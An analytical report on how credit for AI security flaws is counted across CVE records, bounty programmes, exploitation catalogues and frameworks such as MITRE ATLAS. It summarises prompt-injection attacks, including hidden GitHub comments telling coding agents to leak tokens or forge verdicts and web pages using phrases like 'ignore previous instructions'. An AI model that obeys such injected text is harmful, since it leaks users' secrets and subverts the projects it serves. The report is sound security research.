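Suppose security vendors had 30% of the named credits. If 43% of records name a finder (c = 0.43), the vendors' true share could be anywhere from 13%, if they found none of the uncredited flaws, to 70%, if they found all of them. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, and AI records may have more complete credits than others, but the range is too wide to ignore. A firm that wants publicity is also more likely than a hobbyist to make sure the record names it.

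Names can also be misleading. Ari Marzouk, who found many of the 2025 flaws in AI coding tools, appears as "Marzuk" in some places, including Microsoft's credit for the GitHub Copilot flaw. He also uses the handle MaccariTA. A program that counts distinct names could easily count him as three people.

His employer is also missing from Microsoft's credit, which gives only his personal website. The podcast Resilient Cyber introduces him as a Microsoft employee who previously worked at Salesforce and at NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company. He counts as independent here because people are grouped by their stated affiliation, but somebody who looked up his job could reasonably count him under Microsoft, which makes one of the products he tested.

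### Huntr's numbers and other people's flaws

Counting by numbering authority is much easier, because every record identifies the organisation that assigned its number. But the resulting counts can be badly misleading, as Huntr shows.

Adam Nygate founded Huntr, a bug bounty programme that paid people for reporting flaws, in 2020. In April 2021 it became a CVE numbering authority for flaws that people reported to it in other parties' code, according to the CVE Program's *New CNA* (2021). The AI security vendor Protect AI bought Huntr in 2023 and limited it to open-source AI software. Protect AI announced at the time that Huntr had been the world's fifth-largest numbering authority in 2022. The programme covered open-source software in general that year, before the purchase, so the ranking doesn't measure Protect AI's work or research on AI in particular.

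Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* set out how a report became a CVE record:

1. An outside researcher found a flaw and submitted it privately, with a demonstration.
2. Huntr invited the project's maintainer to confirm or reject it. If the maintainer didn't answer, Huntr's staff made the decision within 45 days.
3. If the flaw was real, Huntr paid the researcher and, where appropriate, assigned a CVE number.
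4. Huntr encouraged the maintainer to write a fix and paid for that too.
5. The report became public after 90 days, unless the maintainer asked for a reasonable extension.

The company therefore assigned the CVE number, but a freelance hunter had usually found the flaw. *What is the @huntr_ai CNA?*, a page from a firm that grades CVE data, counts 758 records from Huntr since 2023, including 705 in the last two years. Girnus and colleagues found 3,713 AI-related records in 2024 and 2025 together. The periods don't match exactly, but crediting all of Huntr's records to Protect AI could shift a large part of the total from individual hunters to one security vendor.

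CVELogic, a vulnerability database, lists 20 recent records under Huntr's name. Each has a description and severity score but no finder, so a count based on that page would credit all 20 flaws to Huntr. Three have critical scores and twelve have high ones. Most are ordinary software flaws, such as a leaked password-reset token or a database query that an attacker can alter, and none of the descriptions mentions prompt injection. Four have 2024 identifiers but were published in February 2026, so the year assigned to a flaw depends on whether one uses its identifier or its publication date.

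Press coverage can have the same effect. SecurityWeek's *Easily Exploitable Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Tools* opens with Protect AI warning of critical flaws, and covers 32 that came through the bounty programme. The article explains that members of the Huntr community found them, but someone who read only the opening would probably credit Protect AI's own researchers.

Protect AI still deserves some credit for the discovery of these flaws. It paid for the work, checked reports that maintainers had ignored, and gave bounty hunters a reason to examine small AI projects. Some of the flaws would probably have stayed hidden without the money. But its contribution was funding and organising research, which a fair table would show in a separate column. The table would also note that Huntr excluded Protect AI's own products from the bounty programme and directed people to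 a separate reporting policy for them.

HiddenLayer's *Underscoring commitment to elevating Security for AI standards* (2023) announced that the company could now number flaws in its own products and in third-party software that no other authority covered. HiddenLayer can therefore be both the finder of a flaw and the authority that numbers it. The authority's name alone doesn't show whether its own researchers or someone else found the flaw.

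### How many of the bounty flaws led to a fix?

Ayala and Garcia (2025), both at the University of California, Irvine, collected 6,427 reports on AI and other software from Huntr for *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*. They found that projects had fixed only 50.5% of the AI flaws with a severity rating, compared with 99.7% of the flaws in other software. A CVE number from Huntr was therefore quite weak evidence that anybody had become safer.

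The comparison probably makes AI projects look worse than they are. The AI reports were from September 2023 to February 2025, while the others were from the two years before that, so maintainers had longer to fix the non-AI flaws. The 99.7% fix rate for those flaws is also suspiciously high for open-source software, and it implies that 0.3% were unfixed, while the poster's summary slide gives 0.03%. The results are preliminary, but half of the AI flaws were still unfixed when the reports were already public, which is a poor outcome even if the contrast with other software turns out to be smaller.

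Slow review doesn't seem to explain it, since reviews took 85.7 days on average, close to the 90 days researchers commonly allow. Many of the affected projects have only a few volunteers, who may find it much easier to confirm a flaw than to find time to repair it.

Ayala and Garcia also found that 44.4% of the AI flaws with CVE numbers were missing from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where NIST adds details to CVE records. They partly blame NIST's 2024 backlog. Many security tools use the NVD to warn people about flaws in their software, so those people may never have been warned about the missing flaws. A researcher who counted from the NVD instead of the CVE list would also miss them, and so would underrate freelance hunters.

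Huntr says that Palo Alto Networks, a large security firm, acquired it in July 2025. Huntr stopped accepting reports on open-source software on 30 June 2026 and locked the remaining ones a month later. Any report it hadn't processed by the deadline stays private and earns no bounty. Huntr is turning to hacking competitions, partly to relieve maintainers of checking reports. The resulting drop in its CVE records will not be evidence that AI software has become safer.

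### A small programme and a prolific individual

Trend Micro also runs a reporting programme, the Zero Day Initiative, but its AI collection is much smaller. Girnus and colleagues count 35 AI-related cases, of which 15 affected Nvidia and eight affected the Chinese company Tencent. As with Huntr, the company's employees didn't necessarily find the flaws.

Eight of the 35 cases (23%) have critical severity scores, compared with 11.1% of all AI records with scores. Girnus and colleagues take this as evidence that flaws from such research are more dangerous than the rest. They may be right, but the gap amounts to only about four flaws, and a simpler explanation is that people submit serious flaws because bounty programmes ask for them. Huntr had almost the same proportion of critical cases, 23.6%, in Ayala and Garcia's data. Severity can therefore reflect what a programme pays for as much as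 the skill of the people reporting to it.

Programmes can also change which products researchers examine. In 2025 the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin added a category for AI infrastructure, including Nvidia's Triton server, which runs models for other software. Girnus and colleagues expect this to produce more CVE records, because records increased after the contest added other categories.

Marzouk produced a collection of comparable size in about six months. His series, IDEsaster, covers more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools, including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline. When The Hacker News (2025) reported on it in December, 24 of the flaws had CVE identifiers. He told the publication he was most surprised that several attack chains worked on every AI coding environment he tested.

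Those repeated attacks are the main achievement of his series, and they also inflate its CVE count. A researcher who shows that one attack works on ten products can get ten CVE numbers, the same total someone else could get for finding ten unrelated attacks on a single product.

CVE counts also depend on how product makers handle CVE records. Marzouk's flaws received identifiers at a much higher rate than those in Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs, where only three of the 27 product posts had a named CVE record. *BadVibes* (2026), the slides for a Black Hat talk, tallies command-injection flaws in AI coding tools. For the first eleven products, it reports 21 flaws and lists at most five CVE records. Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro had four flaws each, but Claude Code had two CVE records and Kiro had none. Cursor had three flaws and no records. Ranking the products by CVE records would make Claude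 Code look less safe than Kiro, when the difference may be only that some of Claude Code's flaws received records.

### Six records, counted five ways

The choice of method can change the ranking of finders, as four records from 2025 illustrate. All four have the same root cause, which is that an AI coding assistant can change a settings file and thereby run an attacker's code. The newsletter Vibe Code Directory lists the records, one each for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code and Zed, in its coverage of Marzouk's series. Marzouk, Rehberger and Persistent Security share credit for the Copilot record, CVE-2025-53773.

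Rehberger's other two records from the Month of AI Bugs are both for data leaks. Cursor could leak data through an image in a diagram (CVE-2025-54132), and Claude Code could do so through DNS lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's address (CVE-2025-55284).

| Way of counting | Marzouk | Rehberger | Persistent Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbering authority | 0 | 0 | 0 |
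| Credit, with a full record for every finder | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Credit, with shared records split equally | 3⅓ | 2⅓ | ⅓ |
| Distinct root causes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Most severe flaws only (running code) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Marzouk has the most credited CVE records, and the lead is larger if only the most severe flaws are counted. Rehberger leads if distinct root causes are counted, because his three records describe three different mistakes. None of them would be credited in a count by numbering authority, because none of them assigned the CVE numbers.

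The comparison between groups is just as unstable because it depends on how researchers are classified. Classifying them by the name they publish under gives independent researchers 5⅔ of the six records and the security vendor one third of a record. Classifying them by employer moves Marzouk's share to Microsoft and Rehberger's to the games company Electronic Arts, leaving independent researchers with none. The second method fits Rehberger's work poorly, since he did it on evenings and weekends, but a program that matched names to LinkedIn profiles would produce the same result.

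The root causes are also debatable. Each finder would have one root cause if prompt injection were counted as the cause of all six flaws. Rehberger would have two if only the two data leaks were treated as the same mistake. The same disagreement arises over whether poisoned rule files and tool descriptions are new classes of attack or new channels for an old one.

The six records come from two researchers' series, so they can't show who finds the most flaws in AI coding tools. They do suggest that counting every record suits users, since a user of Zed needs Zed to fix its own copy of the problem. Counting distinct root causes is better for judging who advanced the field, because finding the flaw in a second, third or fourth product mostly confirms that an attack known to work on one tool works on others. Both counts are of little use unless the finders are named.

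### Why 2026 needs its own count

Any ranking that mixes 2026 with earlier years will favour groups active in 2026. From January to October of that year, there were 89,749 new CVE records for all software, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. The monthly total rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Girnus and colleagues had forecast 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related records for the whole year. If AI-related records made up the same share of the catalogue as in 2025, there were already almost 4,000 by the end of October.

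Language models that search for flaws are an obvious possible explanation. Lbath and colleagues identified about 2,600 CVE records that credit a language-model system as a finder, including 268 from 2025 and 2,290 from the first ten months of 2026. These flaws are in all kinds of software, and only some will be in AI products.

The credited records account for only about 2,000 of the roughly 50,000 extra records, or 4%. Because many people use a model without mentioning it and most records name no finder, the true contribution must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

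Garrity (2026), in *The First CVE Wave*, examined the organisations behind the increase earlier in the year. Records from GitHub rose 476%, and those for Google's Chrome browser rose 563%. GitHub said that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of its volume, so one company or researcher is unlikely to have caused its increase. Garrity considers AI tools the most likely explanation for both increases but warns against attributing all of the growth to them. He works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and is one of the six authorities that Lbath and colleagues found responsible for two thirds of the increase.

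The people and organisations finding flaws also seem to be changing. Among records with credits, the number of distinct finders rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and finders with no previous credit received 70% of the credits in 2026. Twenty records was probably an unusual achievement for a researcher in 2023, but in 2026 it might take a few weeks with a good model, although the flaws would be just as real.

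Records that software makers issue for their own products grew by 2.8 times, compared with 1.6 times for records from third-party authorities. Lbath and colleagues suggest that code owners have gained the most from AI tools, which is plausible because they can search their whole codebase and change it straight away. But the comparison groups records by the authority that issued them, so it can repeat the Huntr mistake in reverse. When an outsider reports a flaw to Microsoft and Microsoft assigns the number, the record counts as Microsoft's own.

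It is also becoming harder to say who found a flaw. Naveen Sunkavally, who found one in the messaging software ActiveMQ with Anthropic's Claude, described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". His employer, the security firm Horizon3.ai, could claim that flaw, and so could Anthropic if the credit went to the model. Lbath and colleagues count a record as an AI finding if its credit, or a list from a lab or vendor, names the system or its operator. This rule works for measuring AI's role, but it doesn't settle which company or person gets the credit.

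Finding more flaws doesn't always lead to more valid CVE records. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reviewed five supposedly confirmed flaws from Anthropic's Mythos model and judged that only one deserved a CVE record.

The catalogue's rules are changing in response. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies can assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other organisations' software. The companies must have people check the findings and look for duplicates. If the software's maker isn't a numbering authority, the AI company can assign a number after 72 hours, provided nobody else has. The CVE Program also asks them to record every qualifying flaw that becomes public, however minor. Participating labs could therefore rise quickly in the rankings, both because their models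 find more flaws and because they can record flaws that other finders would have left out.

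## Attack records: which reported flaws were later exploited

A recorded attack shows that somebody with no interest in research credit thought the flaw was worth using, which a count of publications cannot show. But attack records are very incomplete. Victims often don't notice or report attacks, and an attack on a hosted assistant may leave traces only in the product maker's own logs. A report that leads to a quick fix may prevent any attacks, so some of the most useful reports look unimportant by this measure. Attackers also read research, and if they copy a published demonstration, the report appears to have predicted an attack that it helped to cause.

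### How many catalogued flaws attackers have used

In August 2026 Expel, which sells security monitoring, published an analysis of more than 1,250 CVE records for 50 AI products and reported that 4.2% had evidence of exploitation. The 4.2% is not a count of attacks, because Expel also accepted public proof-of-concept code, which is a working demonstration of a flaw, and EPSS scores, which estimate the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. One of the flaws it lists, in Anthropic's Claude Code, has a score of only 0.97%. For a flaw in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, the only evidence given besides the score is a link to a bounty report on Huntr. A researcher's report of a flaw can therefore count as evidence of exploitation.

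The published percentage also seems to describe only the ten products Expel looked at closely, not all 50. Expel lists 33 flaws with such evidence, which is about 4.3% of the 770 records for those ten products but 2.6% of all 1,250. It lists exactly three flaws for each of nine products and six for the tenth. If it chose the worst few for each product, the total mostly reflects how many it decided to list.

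The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a stricter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix the flaws on it. Expel counted 11 AI-related entries, less than 1% of the records it tracks.

| Listed | Product | CVE record | Kind of flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 May 2025 | Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 | Missing login check |
| 25 March 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | Missing login check |
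| 26 March 2026 | Trivy | CVE-2026-33634 | Malicious code planted in the product |
| 8 May 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42208 | SQL injection |
| 21 May 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2025-34291 | Accepts requests from any website |
| 8 June 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 | Command injection |
| 7 July 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-55255 | Users can run each other's workflows |
| 21 July 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-0770 | Missing login check |
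| 5 August 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | Runs an attacker's code |
| 17 August 2026 | Ray | CVE-2025-62593 | A web page can send commands to a developer's computer |
| 19 August 2026 | MLflow | CVE-2026-64849 | Not described by Expel |

Six of the eleven are in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. Expel traces all six to Langflow running code or a workflow without properly checking who is asking. LiteLLM, which gives programs a single connection to many models, has two entries for types of flaw much older than language models. Trivy is a security scanner from Aqua Security, not an AI product. Its entry is for malicious code that somebody planted in it, so the attack created the flaw.

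None of the ten described entries is a prompt injection. This fits Shifat and colleagues' finding that most catalogued flaws in language-model packages are familiar coding errors. The lack of prompt injections is weak evidence that attackers ignore them, because KEV entries need a CVE number and flaws in hosted assistants seldom get one.

The list also gives little indication of which group's research came first, because Expel doesn't name the finders. Sorting the entries by group would require checking the advisory for each flaw, and even those may not identify the finder. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026), writing for Ray's maker Anyscale, thanks "external researchers" for the Ray report without naming them.

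According to Saglam, Anyscale published the flaw and its fix on 26 November 2025, and CISA listed it 264 days later. Most of the other entries probably took less time. Eight have identifiers from 2026, including the Langflow flaw that CISA listed on 25 March, so that one was probably listed within about twelve weeks of receiving its identifier. These intervals measure only the time until CISA listed each flaw, and the attacks may have started much earlier.

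A KEV listing seems to get defenders' attention. Expel checked whether three widely used scanners could detect each flaw, and found 94% coverage for the KEV entries compared with 60% for its whole list of 33. Expel thinks scanner makers respond to publicity about attacks. If so, proof that a flaw has been exploited protects people in a way that the original report of the flaw often doesn't.

### ShadowRay

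The best-documented attacks on AI software used a flaw in Ray that isn't among those eleven entries. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many computers. Users send it programs to run through a dashboard, which in 2023 required no login. Anyone who could reach the dashboard over a network could run commands on the machines behind it.

Berenice Flores Garcia of the security testing firm Bishop Fox published an advisory about this on 27 November 2023. Her example was a job that printed the machine's list of user accounts. Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex also reported flaws in Ray around that time, five in all. Oligo Security says some of the disclosures were simultaneous.

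Anyscale replied within three days, in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed four of the flaws but said the missing login was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so Anyscale argued that the owner has to keep strangers off the network. It also worried that a login would make people careless about securing the network. It still promised to add one in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

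This argument is coherent, but it depends on users reading and following the warning. Oligo Security found that Ray's official deployment guide encouraged people to make the dashboard reachable from every network the machine was on, and the industry experts it consulted had never heard of the job feature. The dispute also helped to hide the problem. The CVE record, CVE-2023-48022, was tagged "disputed", and many scanners skip records with that tag. Google's open-source vulnerability database did not include the record.

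In March 2024 Oligo, which sells protection for running software, reported that attackers had already compromised thousands of Ray servers. The attackers mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, but the servers also exposed database passwords, keys to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Intruders could also have altered the models. Oligo's estimate of almost a billion dollars is the full value of every machine that might have been compromised, not the damage done.

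The oldest intrusion that Oligo Security found was on 5 September 2023, 83 days before Bishop Fox's advisory. The advisory therefore came too late to warn the first victims or help their attackers, though it may have helped later attackers. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* credits Oligo with discovering the flaw, but Oligo credits the earlier reports. Oligo's contribution was to find the victims, which nobody had done when Anyscale was deciding whether the problem was real.

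Ray changed slowly even after this evidence. Anyscale released a tool for checking whether a server was exposed, according to *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024), but Ray still had no login. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz) reported a second campaign, in which different attackers exploited the same flaw. They used Ray's own scheduling to spread from machine to machine, used only about 60% of the processing power to avoid notice, and shut down rival criminals' mining programs. Lumelsky and Elbaz, who work at Oligo, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Many of those servers may not have been compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys set up to attract attackers.

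Ray gained an optional login in version 2.52.0, on 26 November 2025, almost exactly two years after Anyscale had promised one. The release came eight days after the second Oligo report, probably too soon for the report to have prompted the change. A more likely cause is the Ray flaw now in the KEV catalogue, which Anyscale fixed in the same release. Ray was designed to block commands from web pages by rejecting requests labelled as coming from a browser, but scripts in Firefox and Safari can change that label. By also tricking the browser into treating the attacker's site and the developer's computer as the same place, a malicious page or advertisement could run commands on that computer.

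Saglam says that a login would stop this attack, because the page can't know the secret token. The advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) attributes the flaw to the long-standing decision to leave Ray without a login. Adding one, which Anyscale declined to do in 2023, would therefore have prevented both problems. The login was still off by default in August 2026, though Anyscale was working towards turning it on. The current entry in Google's OSV database, *CVE-2023-48022*, still marks the original flaw as disputed.

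Security vendors were right about Ray, but their discovery of the flaw was probably not very valuable. Anyscale had deliberately designed Ray without a login, several parties were examining the software at the same time, and at least one attacker found the flaw before the vendors did. Oligo's evidence of actual victims was much harder to obtain.

### Injected instructions on the web

Prompt injection leaves text behind, so researchers can search for it instead of waiting for a victim to report an attack. Two teams did this on a large scale in 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) reports a search of the web by a team of academics and one independent researcher.

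Researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 copy of the public web for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After they removed tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about ten injections per million addresses. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections.

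Only 13 of these injections were attempts to get secrets or the system's hidden instructions. In 8,894 cases, the aim was to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce rubbish, and the most common wording was a request for random numbers. In 4,093, it was to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and in 3,096, to expose automated visitors, for instance by telling any AI to include a certain word in its reply. A further purpose, found in 1,521 cases, was to promote a product, a source or a job candidate. An injection could have more than one purpose.

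Site operators put about four fifths of the injections on their own sites. Many seem to be protests against companies that collect web pages for AI. Researchers had been demonstrating a quite different kind of attack, in which a stranger steals a user's data.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, giving each model the page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received the page as plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs, probably because plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden.

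This search looked for stock phrases on public web pages, so it would have missed more careful attacks. EchoLeak, for example, arrived by email, and its wording would not have matched the list. We therefore can't use the 13 cases to estimate how often people try to steal data from assistants that read private inboxes.

### Attacks on coding agents at GitHub

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub, where many projects now use AI agents to sort bug reports and review code. Anyone with an account can file a bug report, and the agent that reads it may hold passwords or be able to change the project. Both authors work at the security vendor Radware, and Nakibly is also at the Technion, an Israeli university, so the study counts as mixed.

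The researchers first searched for suspicious phrases, but 116 of the 123 matches they reviewed were false positives, including many reports and discussions of prompt injection. They then looked instead for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They scanned 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, mostly from June to September 2026 but some from as early as August 2025. Language models narrowed down the results, and people reviewed the remaining 5,251.

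Of the 2,281 hidden messages to AI systems that remained after this review, only 43 were attacks, or about one attack per 3.3 million items. Two thirds of the messages came from projects coordinating their own agents. Most of the rest set rules for contributors' agents or gave an AI reviewer writing instructions, such as to use Japanese. The team's language model had labelled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks, but the reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels.

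The 43 attacks were more deliberate than most of the injections on the web. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to get the agent to do a job for the attacker, and eight to forge the agent's decision about a bug report or code change. Nineteen of the 43 targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In one, an ordinary-looking bug report for Google's Gemini CLI contained a hidden instruction to copy an access token to a place where it could leak. The instruction named the tool the agent used to run commands, so the attacker had evidently studied the project's setup.

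There were fewer than 43 attackers, because one account posted eleven of the attacks on one day, asking agents to star its projects. Some of the other attackers may have been security researchers looking for a bounty, since six sent data to services that researchers like to use for testing. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets.

They also replayed the attacks against five current models with simulated tools. Four models never followed the attackers' instructions. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, at least partly followed those in eight of the 43 attacks, including four of the eight attacks meant to forge a decision and four of the 19 meant to steal secrets. None worked once the hidden comments were removed. This suggests that a project running a cheap model on every new bug report is taking a real risk, but nobody knows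 whether any of the 43 attacks succeeded against its actual target.

### Whose scenarios came true?

Several kinds of researcher had described attacks like these beforehand.

| Published scenario | Who published it | What attack records show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands sent to Ray without a login | Bishop Fox, 2023 (security vendor) | Thousands of compromised servers, some before the report |
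| Code hidden in model files | Trail of Bits, 2021 (security vendor) | About 100 malicious models on Hugging Face by early 2024 |
| Instructions in a GitHub bug report | Invariant Labs, May 2025 (AI security vendor) | 39 of the 43 attacks on GitHub, success unknown |
| Text that makes a model give the wrong verdict | Branch and colleagues, 2022 (mixed) | Eight attempts on GitHub, success unknown |
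| Invisible characters | Goodside, 2024 (independent) | One project description, which asked for praise |
| Theft of a user's data through an assistant | Greshake and colleagues, 2023 (mixed); Rehberger, from 2023 (independent) | 13 requests for secrets or hidden instructions on the web; private inboxes not searched |

Security vendors have the best record on the software around models, where the damage is also best documented. They examined the products that attackers later exploited, although their predictions were not very surprising, since attackers have always looked for servers without a login.

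Invariant Labs showed in May 2025 that a malicious bug report on GitHub could make an agent leak private code. Nakibly and Babo also cite later demonstrations by the security firm Aikido and by a researcher, Guan, who stole passwords and tokens from agents through bug comments and the titles of code changes. Rehberger's August 2025 series also covered data theft from coding agents. Invariant, a vendor, therefore described this route first, although the general method came from Greshake's mixed team. The GitHub data begins in August 2025, so it can't show whether anyone used this route before Invariant's report.

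Forged decisions had the highest success rate when Nakibly and Babo replayed the GitHub attacks. That makes two old classification tests, Preamble's true-or-false test on GPT-3 and Selvi's hate-speech example, more relevant than they seemed when compared with stolen emails.

Goodside's technique of hiding instructions in invisible characters, by contrast, is rare in the places researchers have searched. Nakibly and Babo decoded any invisible characters in two million project descriptions and found one instruction to an AI. Ordinary hidden comments can carry the same instructions with less effort. The study did not cover the coding-rule files that Pillar Security warned about.

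No attacks from the purely academic classes, such as copying a model or working out whose records trained it, appear in the KEV list or in either measurement. These sources could not easily capture them, because a thief copies a model by sending ordinary queries to a service that is working as designed. Similarly, if criminals used the leaks Rehberger found in ChatGPT and Copilot before they were fixed, the evidence would be in OpenAI's and Microsoft's logs, where outside researchers can't count it.

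## Framework entries: whose findings ATLAS, OWASP and NIST recorded

Few security teams have time to read every new report of a flaw, so many check their defences against shared frameworks that sort attacks into named categories. Three are prominent in AI security. MITRE ATLAS, from a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues what attackers do. OWASP's lists prioritise risks for developers, and NIST's taxonomy defines terms for attacks on machine learning. An entry can bring a finding to people who have never heard of whoever made it. But someone has to propose or cite the finding first, and some groups have more reason to do that than others.

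### How a finding gets in

ATLAS consists mainly of techniques and case studies. A technique is a general action, such as poisoning an AI agent's memory. A case study describes one attack step by step and links each step to a technique. Anyone can propose either to MITRE, which decides what to publish. When the project began in 2020, it asked contributors for attacks on commercial systems in production. Many academic experiments would not have qualified, because the researchers had trained the target models themselves.

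Companies also have a more direct route into ATLAS through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), whose members fund joint research. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe Secure AI, a project that CTID started in 2024 so that its members could strengthen ATLAS. The project has helped to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations, including five banks and four security firms but no universities. The 2024 partners also included the security vendors HiddenLayer and Cato Networks, according to CTID's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024).

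OWASP publishes a top ten for applications built on language models and, since December 2025, another for AI agents. Volunteers, many of whom work for security vendors, draft the categories in working groups. Steve Wilson, who started the language-model list in 2023, worked for Contrast Security and later for Exabeam, both security vendors. The 2025 edition of that list puts prompt injection first and cites a more varied group of sources for it, including two of Rehberger's posts on ChatGPT plugins, the papers by Greshake's and Zou's mixed teams, and design advice from the security firm Kudelski.

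NIST's taxonomy is a more conventional publication, in which named authors review the research literature and revise a draft after public comment. The March 2025 edition had six authors. Two came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security vendor that Cisco had bought, and the others came from NIST, Northeastern University, and the British and American government institutes for AI safety. A literature review favours people who write papers, so the taxonomy covers academic attacks such as membership inference fully. Its account of indirect prompt injection draws heavily on Greshake and colleagues.

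OWASP and NIST identify finders only through references like these. ATLAS case studies name the researchers who demonstrated an attack or, for a real incident, usually whoever reported it, so these entries are much easier to count by group.

### The case studies by finder

ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE's data file for release 2026.07, *ATLAS* (2026), numbers them from 0 to at least 66, so the total had roughly doubled in ten months. EC-Council (2026), a training company, gave a total of 57 in August, but this was probably out of date, since it matches the numbering at the end of March.

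The table covers the 40 case studies numbered 27 to 66, which MITRE added from April 2025 onwards. An exercise is a test or demonstration by researchers, and an incident involves a real attacker. For incidents, the table counts whoever reported the attack.

| Group | Exercises | Incidents | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security vendors | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Independent researchers | 7 | 0 | 7 |
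| Product makers | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Mixed teams | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Academic groups | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Government | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| News outlet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 11 | 40 |

Security vendors have 23 of the 40, which is more than half. Their total rises to 28 if Microsoft is counted as a vendor, because it sells security products, and vendors get full credit for the two mixed cases.

Rehberger has four of the seven independent cases, more than any company in the table. The four are an image leak from Google Bard, false memories in ChatGPT, delayed instructions in Gemini, and a trick on Claude's computer-use agent. PromptRiskDB's *ChatGPT Conversation Exfiltration* reproduces an earlier ATLAS case study of his on the ChatGPT image leak, so he has at least five in all. Willison has none, as expected in a catalogue of attacks.

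The only purely academic case comes from three universities in China and Australia. Their researchers found 20 flaws in 11 tools for building language-model applications, all of which let an attacker run code. One of the tools was Langflow, which later accounted for six of the eleven AI-related entries in CISA's list of exploited flaws, though those six may be different from the flaws the researchers found.

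ATLAS understates the academic contribution in at least one case. It credits the calendar attack on Gemini to SafeBreach alone, although two of the three researchers, Nassi and Cohen, were at universities. The table counts that team as mixed. ATLAS also includes Morris II, the email worm that Nassi and Cohen built with Bitton, but it has a lower entry number and falls outside the table.

Academics did slightly better in the early years. In an older version of the data from MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, two of the first eleven case studies came from universities. A Berkeley group had copied commercial translation services and used the copies to find inputs that made Google Translate produce vulgar output. Researchers at Brown University had rebuilt GPT-2 from public information before OpenAI released the full model. That is still a small share, given that academics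 first reported most of the older flaw classes. The preference for attacks on commercial products probably explains much of it.

### What the incidents add

Neither academics nor independent researchers reported any of the eleven incidents, mostly because companies that guard customers' systems or run AI services see attacks that outsiders don't. Sysdig, a cloud security firm, discovered criminals using stolen passwords to run language models at other people's expense, and estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. Koi, another security firm, reported a fake tool for connecting AI agents to the email service Postmark. Its maker published harmless versions until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, then released one that secretly copied every email to him.

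Two incidents involve attacks that academics had studied long before and that aren't in the list of exploited flaws. MITRE records Anthropic's report that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic competes with all three, so it isn't neutral, but only a company in its position could have counted the queries. The other incident concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Attackers altered company logos by hand, which fooled the part of the detector that compared images, but other parts still caught the pages. Academics were therefore right to warn that image classifiers could be fooled, although these attackers used much simpler methods than most papers describe.

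Some of the other incidents have little to do with flaws in AI systems. LAMEHUG, for example, is malware that uses a language model to write its commands. ATLAS includes it because attackers used AI, so not all eleven incidents confirm earlier research.

The distinction between exercises and incidents has also been inconsistent. The older data labels a break-in at the face-recognition company Clearview AI as an incident, although researchers at the security firm spiderSilk carried it out.

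Trend Micro's case study shows why readers should check how MITRE labels an entry. Companies store software in registries as packages called containers, some of which include AI models. Trend Micro found more than 8,000 registries exposed to the internet. About 70% let strangers change the contents, and the registries held 1,453 models that an attacker could perhaps have replaced with malicious ones. In its announcement, Trend Micro describes the case study as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack" and as a "real-world scenario". MITRE filed it as an exercise, and the entry describes what an adversary could do with such access but mentions no actual attacker or victim.

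### Zenity and the agent techniques

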